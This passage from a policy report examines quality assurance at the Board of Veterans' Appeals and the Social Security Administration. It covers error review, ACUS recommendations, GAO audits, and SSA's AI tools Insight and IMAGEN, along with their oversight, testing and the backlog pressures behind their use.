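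A better explanation is that the Board also used the program to produce an accuracy rate for Congress and the public. For more than a decade it reported a rate of 91 to 95 percent, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Strict reviewers would have lowered that figure, and the researchers found that the Board counted errors very leniently. When reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-fourths of the time. The reported rate stayed in the same range even when the Board increased its output from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. The Board claimed 94 percent accuracy for 2018, as Ho and Marcus noted in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

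The lenient count also left the program little chance to improve results. If reviewers found errors in only six of every 100 drafts, they could change at most six, even if the judges accepted every correction.

The three-fourths figure is not an error rate for all the Board's decisions, because veterans presumably appeal the weaker ones. The experiment also would have missed any improvement shared by reviewed and unreviewed cases, which could have occurred if judges wrote every draft more carefully because any of them might be reviewed. The high remand rate gives little sign of such an improvement, but the study is strongest as evidence that checking individual drafts did not help the veterans in those cases.

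One author, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office and came to doubt that its work was benefiting veterans. He complained that some of the Board's best attorneys were producing an essentially arbitrary number when they could have been reducing errors. The study shows that an agency can run a quality assurance system for years without finding out whether it works, though it does not show that every such system will fail. Ames and his co-authors concluded that accuracy required outside intervention and oversight as well as management inside the agency. ACUS's advice on disclosure would make such oversight easier.

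The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used ACUS's recommendation as one of its standards for judging the Board in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). It found that reviewers still looked only for errors they considered "undebatable." In fiscal 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the Board's newer appeals process, for an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. The yearly sample had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, but a larger sample would not catch the many errors that the standard excludes. Over 80 percent of the cases that veterans took to court from 2019 to 2022 were returned to the Board at least in part, most often because it had not explained its findings adequately.

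The Board did not know whether its judges corrected the errors that reviewers pointed out. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

### Judges' independence

GAO also told the Board to study how it could assess consistency between judges, as ACUS had recommended. The Board refused, arguing that it would be wrong to force consistency on judges who must apply the law independently to the facts of each case. It added that remands are a poor measure of a judge's work, since most come from agreements between the parties rather than court rulings.

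GAO replied that it was not asking the Board to force any result. Some variation is normal, but a large difference can reveal a misunderstanding of the law. For example, a judge might misread a precedent about a certain disease and grant far more claims involving that disease than colleagues do. Ray told GAO that SSA's heat maps had also revealed when a single judge kept making the same error, and that judge then received direct feedback.

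The Board's objection is a good reason not to set targets for how often judges grant claims, but a weaker reason not to look at the data, because independence does not entitle a judge to apply the wrong rule. Still, information collected for training can later be used to pressure judges. The Board already considers court decisions when it evaluates its judges' performance, and a House bill drafted in March 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Board track which members' decisions the court later vacated.

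Changes in constitutional law could make judges more vulnerable to such pressure. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the President, a department head or a court must appoint the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges. An essay from the Cato Institute (2021) warned that courts might next make such judges easier to remove, which would increase their political accountability but reduce their independence. A judge with less job security has more reason to worry about who can see a record of their errors. To follow ACUS's general advice to preserve independence, agencies therefore need specific rules on who may use quality data and for what purpose.

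According to GAO's follow-up, by June 2024 the Board had begun requiring judges to say in writing whether they agreed with a reviewer's criticism and were correcting the error. It had also consulted SSA about heat maps, but it still rejected the study of consistency.

### Lessons from SSA for AI

Glaze and colleagues gave much of the credit for Insight and the data projects before it to leaders in the appeals office, who protected exploratory work from demands for immediate results. But they did not want other agencies to copy all of SSA's workarounds. Employees who worked on these projects had no clear path to promotion, and advancement could take them away from work they were good at.

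The report emphasizes the value of people who understand both the agency's law and computing. Such a person can tell whether an idea would help adjudicators, check that it fits the rules and build a prototype without waiting for a separate technical team. Agencies could write broader job descriptions to accommodate them, or borrow experts from universities. Having such staff also partly answers an objection by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who argue, according to the Cato Institute essay, that agencies weaken the case for their own authority when they hand decisions to systems they do not understand. Staff who can inspect and challenge the software reduce that risk if the agency listens to them.

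Another lesson is that agencies need operational data, such as records of what employees do and how long each task takes, to tell whether an AI tool performs better than the process it replaces. The report recommends collecting much of this data automatically, but acknowledges that employees may object to the monitoring. It suggests that managers could promise not to use the data in performance evaluations. It also calls for letting developers test software safely on copies of real case data, because invented test files often lack the complications of real ones.

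Agencies should also check whether their staff agree on what the rules mean before building software to apply them. After SSA's earlier work on training and clearer policies, users were more likely to agree with the interpretation of the rules built into Insight.

Glaze and colleagues recommend trying tools early on a small scale, as SSA did with Insight. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office also piloted a tool, Sigma, to help examiners search for earlier inventions. The office learned in the pilot that Sigma did not help examiners without a background in computer science, and it decided not to introduce the tool across the agency. Glaze and colleagues warn against burdening every pilot with layers of review and would match the scrutiny to the risk. That makes sense for a tool that a few volunteers are testing, but an agency should require stronger evidence before it makes the tool compulsory.

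Agencies have to keep evaluating an AI tool for adjudication after its launch. They often pay a large team to build a software product and a small one to maintain it, but an AI tool needs more support because policies and working practices keep changing. The authors suggest that due process may oblige agencies to keep improving. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the benefit of an additional safeguard against its burden on the government, and AI could reduce that burden by making errors cheaper to prevent.

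Their most important warning is about systems trained to make decisions themselves. A supervised learning model learns from past cases and their outcomes, so it also learns the mistakes in those outcomes. Suppose two judges each decided 100 nearly identical claims, and one granted 80 while the other granted 20. A model trained on only the facts and outcomes of these claims would estimate a 50 percent chance of an award. It could not determine which judge was right, or whether either was. If the data also included which judge had each case, the model could predict outcomes more accurately by copying each judge's habits.

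Glaze and colleagues write that such inconsistencies limit how well a model can perform. They advise agencies to first use the inconsistencies they find to improve human decisions, through training and tools that leave people in charge, and not simply to filter out the bad cases. After a period of better decisions, an agency might have a record good enough to train "a responsible decision-making AI system."

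That plan depends on the assisting tool being right. If its flags reflect a mistaken reading of a rule and staff defer to them, decisions will become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A model trained on those decisions would learn the same mistake, and their consistency would make the mistake harder to notice. Before training the model, an agency would need reviewers to check a sample of the decisions against the law and the evidence, without seeing the tool's flags.

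## Quality assurance and AI at ACUS and SSA, 2022 to 2026

On January 21, 2026, ACUS adopted Recommendation 2026-3, on how agencies should organize and run the offices that hold hearings and decide appeals. Jennifer Lee Koh, a law professor at Pepperdine University, wrote the report behind it after studying 15 of these offices at nine agencies, including SSA. In *Improving Agency Adjudication Offices*, published in The Regulatory Review, Koh notes that ACUS had not studied the subject directly for several decades.

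In 2021 ACUS advised agencies on designing quality assurance systems. In its new recommendation, ACUS treats quality assurance as a routine part of running an office (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2026). It advises agencies, especially those with many cases, to use their case management systems to track the data on decision quality described in the 2021 recommendation. These systems should also track delays, staffing and resources, including how long employees take to review a file and issue a sound decision. ACUS also advises agencies to let managers use the 2021 quality assurance techniques, along with training and peer feedback.

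Keeping these records together matters because fast work in one office can create work in another. Suppose one hearing office spends eight hours on each decision, and the Appeals Council remands 10 of every 100. A second office spends six hours on each and gets 16 remands per 100. The second office saves 200 hours per 100 decisions, so it would look more efficient to an agency that tracked only output. But if each remand takes 40 hours of extra work, the six additional remands add 240 hours, and six more claimants have to wait.

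ACUS also wants each adjudication office to have a senior official who performs or oversees quality assurance, or who works with another part of the agency that does. An official clearly responsible for quality records would have more reason to keep them, and so could prevent lapses like those at SSA's appeals office, which stopped tracking Insight's performance, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which lost error data.

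The recommendation does not cover initial benefit decisions that a judge can later decide afresh. At SSA, it therefore applies to the hearing offices and the Appeals Council but not to the state agencies that make the first decisions. The recommendation contains no separate advice on AI, though ACUS urges agencies to modernize their electronic systems so that they collect accurate data.

### What agencies may do with a judge's record

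Federal law prohibits agencies from rating the job performance of administrative law judges or giving them awards and incentives. ACUS therefore recommends performance appraisals only for other adjudicators and for support staff. An agency can still train administrative law judges, give them feedback and set expectations for their work. If an agency uses performance metrics to set those expectations, ACUS advises it to publish the metrics and explain how it developed them.

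At SSA, managers could therefore consider Insight's quality flags when appraising a decision writer, but not when rating the judge who signs the decision. Appraising writers this way would give them another reason to clear flags with superficial edits. The ban also does not protect members of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, who are not administrative law judges.

Agencies must assign administrative law judges to cases in rotation as far as practicable, so judges in the same office should receive broadly similar cases. This makes it easier to compare judges fairly, because a large gap between their award rates is less likely to come from differences in their cases. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), the work of a task force on AI and disability benefits, attributes part of the improvement in consistency among SSA's judges to data analysis, but notes that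 the judges still differ.

It is unclear how many agencies have followed the 2021 recommendation. Neither Recommendation 2026-3 nor Koh's essay names an agency that has adopted it, though neither was meant to survey compliance. The best-documented use of the 2021 recommendation is still GAO's 2023 audit of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and the Board rejected part of the advice.

### Insight and IMAGEN

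The Social Security Administration (2024) listed Insight as a tool for both hearings and appeals in a January 2024 inventory. In April 2025, the National Academy of Social Insurance task force described it as still in use at both levels. Its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Insight is separate from Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN), which SSA developed to help staff find relevant evidence in medical records. The two tools process different documents at different stages of a claim.

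| | Insight | IMAGEN |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Hearing decisions, including drafts | Medical records |
| Used for | Hearings and appeals | Initial claims, reconsiderations and reviews of people already receiving benefits |
| Main users | Hearing and appeals staff | Some state disability examiners |
| Main output | Quality flags | Organized and searchable evidence |

IMAGEN addresses the difficulty of searching large claim files. One claimant's records can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80 percent of them unstructured, and a study cited by the task force estimated that half of the material repeats earlier reports. SSA's inventory also describes IMAGEN as a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance," which would go well beyond searching a file.

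A search tool can influence a decision even if it recommends nothing. The task force gives the example of software that highlights only evidence in favor of an award. If it highlights nothing, an examiner might conclude that the claim is weak, although the software may have missed something or the claimant's doctor may never have sent the records.

As SSA describes them, neither tool checks whether a judge described the medical evidence correctly. Software that compared statements in a decision with the records they cite could catch some of these mistakes, but it would need its own tests.

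In October 2024, SSA began a project that combines work on medical records with checks on reasoning. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, the fund is investing about $1.98 million to improve IMAGEN and SSA's National Case Processing System. The project is supposed to flag possible problems in the reasons for decisions and give adjudicators real-time feedback. The fund expects it to save time and improve accuracy, but has published no results and does not mention Insight.

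SSA also uses machine learning to select the awards and denials most likely to contain errors for human quality review. Reviewers who see only the finished file can miss problems with how an examiner put it together. SSA's reviews generally find that state agencies' awards are highly accurate, but the task force points out that these reviews rely on the evidence the examiner collected. If one state orders medical examinations more often than another, two similar claimants could end up with different files, and reviewers could find no error in either decision.

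The task force estimates that 48 percent of the initial denials that claimants appeal eventually become awards. A claimant's condition can worsen and new evidence can arrive during an appeal, so this figure is not an error rate. But it suggests that SSA could save time and spare claimants a long wait by finding missing evidence earlier. The task force wants AI tools to identify incomplete files and suggest what information is missing, and wants staff to spend any time they save on those claims.

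### The missing evaluation of Insight

The 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General appears to be the latest public evaluation of Insight. The task force cites that audit and the chapter by Glaze and colleagues, but no later test. In August 2024 Senator Ron Wyden asked SSA what AI it used in disability decisions and how it measured each system's success. The task force's account of SSA's reply describes the tools but gives no performance figures.

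SSA hired the research firm Abt Associates to check another tool, Quick Disability Determinations, for bias. This model searches initial applications for claims that SSA will very probably grant and can decide quickly. Abt found that most of the selected cases involved cancer and that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented, but it did not reach a firm conclusion about bias. The study shows that SSA can open a disability tool to outside researchers and publish their findings. A similar study of Insight could measure how many errors it misses.

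In October 2026 SSA announced that it had redesigned the decision documents for certain fully favorable hearing decisions, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026). The report does not mention Insight or automated checking, so it does not show whether the redesign affects either.

### Risk labels and safeguards

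Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems and mark those that are "high-impact." High-impact systems are subject to requirements including testing before deployment, independent review, continued monitoring, a human failsafe and a way to appeal. SSA reported 33 AI systems in the 2025 inventory and marked nine as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from government data. These totals do not show whether Insight was among the 33 or whether it was marked high-impact.

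Either label is possible. An earlier federal policy, which the Trump administration later repealed, reserved its strictest rules for AI whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or access to services. If SSA applied a similar test, it could argue that Insight only points out possible errors and that people make the decisions. But a flag can lead a judge to change a finding or an analyst to recommend a remand, and both can affect whether a claimant receives benefits.

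The public cannot always see whether an agency has met its obligations for a high-impact system. The federal inventory has no answer on testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems and lists an established appeal process for only 16. An agency may have tested a system even if its testing field is empty, and these government-wide totals do not show how well SSA has documented its own nine systems.

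SSA has published an AI strategy and a plan for complying with the Office of Management and Budget memorandum that sets the current rules. Its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* summarizes the strategy, which aims to deliver value, build employees' skills, improve technology and data, and strengthen oversight. The summary contains no specific commitments on testing or human review. SSA also calls its AI "super intelligence," or SI, a term that usually means a system far more capable than people. The new name does not indicate a new kind of system, since it covers tools that SSA has used for more than 20 years.

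SSA was more specific about human oversight in its reply to Wyden. It said it trains employees to check the output of Insight and IMAGEN against policy and holds them responsible for the output's accuracy. SSA also required an impact assessment, a list of risks and a description of the model for every AI use, plus a report on bias for any use that could affect people's rights. It adopted these measures under Biden administration rules. In April 2025, the task force could not tell which of them would remain in place after the change of government and a large reorganization at SSA.

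### The task force's warnings

The National Academy of Social Insurance is a nonpartisan organization of experts on programs such as Social Security. Its task force included researchers, claimants' advocates, technology company employees and representatives of a union for federal workers. Some members therefore had a stake in questions about staffing, but others worked for companies that develop AI.

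The task force set out four principles:

- SSA should not use AI to limit the rights of applicants and beneficiaries, or let it have the final say in denying benefits.
- People should make disability decisions.
- SSA should prevent and reduce bias.
- AI should make the system fairer overall, including for people whose claims it cannot speed up.

To put these principles into practice, the task force called for oversight from inside and outside SSA, tools that outsiders can test, stricter purchasing rules, continued evaluation, and protection of personal data.

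It also warned that human review can weaken over time. Employees may check a new tool's output carefully during testing but later accept it without much thought, a tendency known as automation bias. Heavy caseloads make this more likely. An early pilot could therefore make human oversight look stronger than it will be a few years later. SSA could check for this by periodically giving experienced users decisions with known errors, some of them unflagged.

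SSA told the task force that it might use generative AI, which produces new text, to help write decisions. This would make such checks more important, because a fluent draft could still misdescribe the medical evidence.

### Staff cuts and the case for more AI

SSA was under pressure to work faster. Pending initial disability claims had risen from 523,000 in 2017 to about 1.2 million in July 2024, and the average wait had grown from 110 days to 231 in August 2024. The task force found it "premature" to assume that AI would make employees more productive. It cited projections that the backlog would grow substantially without more money and staff, even if productivity rose.

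In March 2025, acting SSA commissioner Leland Dudek sent employees a three-month plan that promoted staff reductions and called for more AI, according to Government Executive's *SSA head’s 3-month plan touts workforce reductions while calling for identity* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025) reports that SSA had said it intended to use technology and AI to make up for the cuts. The new chatbot was meant to help employees with writing, summaries, research and computer code.

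Jack Smalligan, one of the task force's two principal investigators, objected to this order of events in the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* (2025). He said SSA should put the principles and safeguards into practice before cutting staff on the assumption that AI could do their work.

SSA then reported a 30 percent reduction in the backlog, and it processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025, 10 percent more than the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. The average time for an initial claim dropped by almost 45 days from January 2025, and the average for a hearing fell to 265 days, the lowest in two decades. Commissioner Frank Bisignano credited "smarter technology," cooperation with the states and a focus on efficiency.

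These results are evidence against the projection of a growing backlog, at least in the short run. They do not show how much of the gain came from AI, or whether decisions became more or less accurate. Some mistaken denials would come to light only later, through appeals and remands. Judging the change would require SSA to publish accuracy results from random samples of decisions made before and after it, reviewed under the same standard.

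SSA now wants to expand its use of AI. In June 2026 its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said that agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, was ready for use in agencies' main work. He added, MeriTalk reported, that agencies would need strict governance, continuous testing and modern data systems to realize its potential.

On August 14, the Social Security Administration (SSA) asked companies, researchers and the public for advice on a new AI strategy, with replies due by September 28. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) covers how to choose AI projects, recruit specialists, build the technical systems, train staff and govern the results. SSA asked about direct hiring, fellowships and temporary assignments, which could ease hiring problems like the one its appeals office once had. It also asked how to balance speed of deployment with accountability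 and public trust. It did not specifically ask how to measure the accuracy of disability decisions, although respondents could raise any relevant subject.
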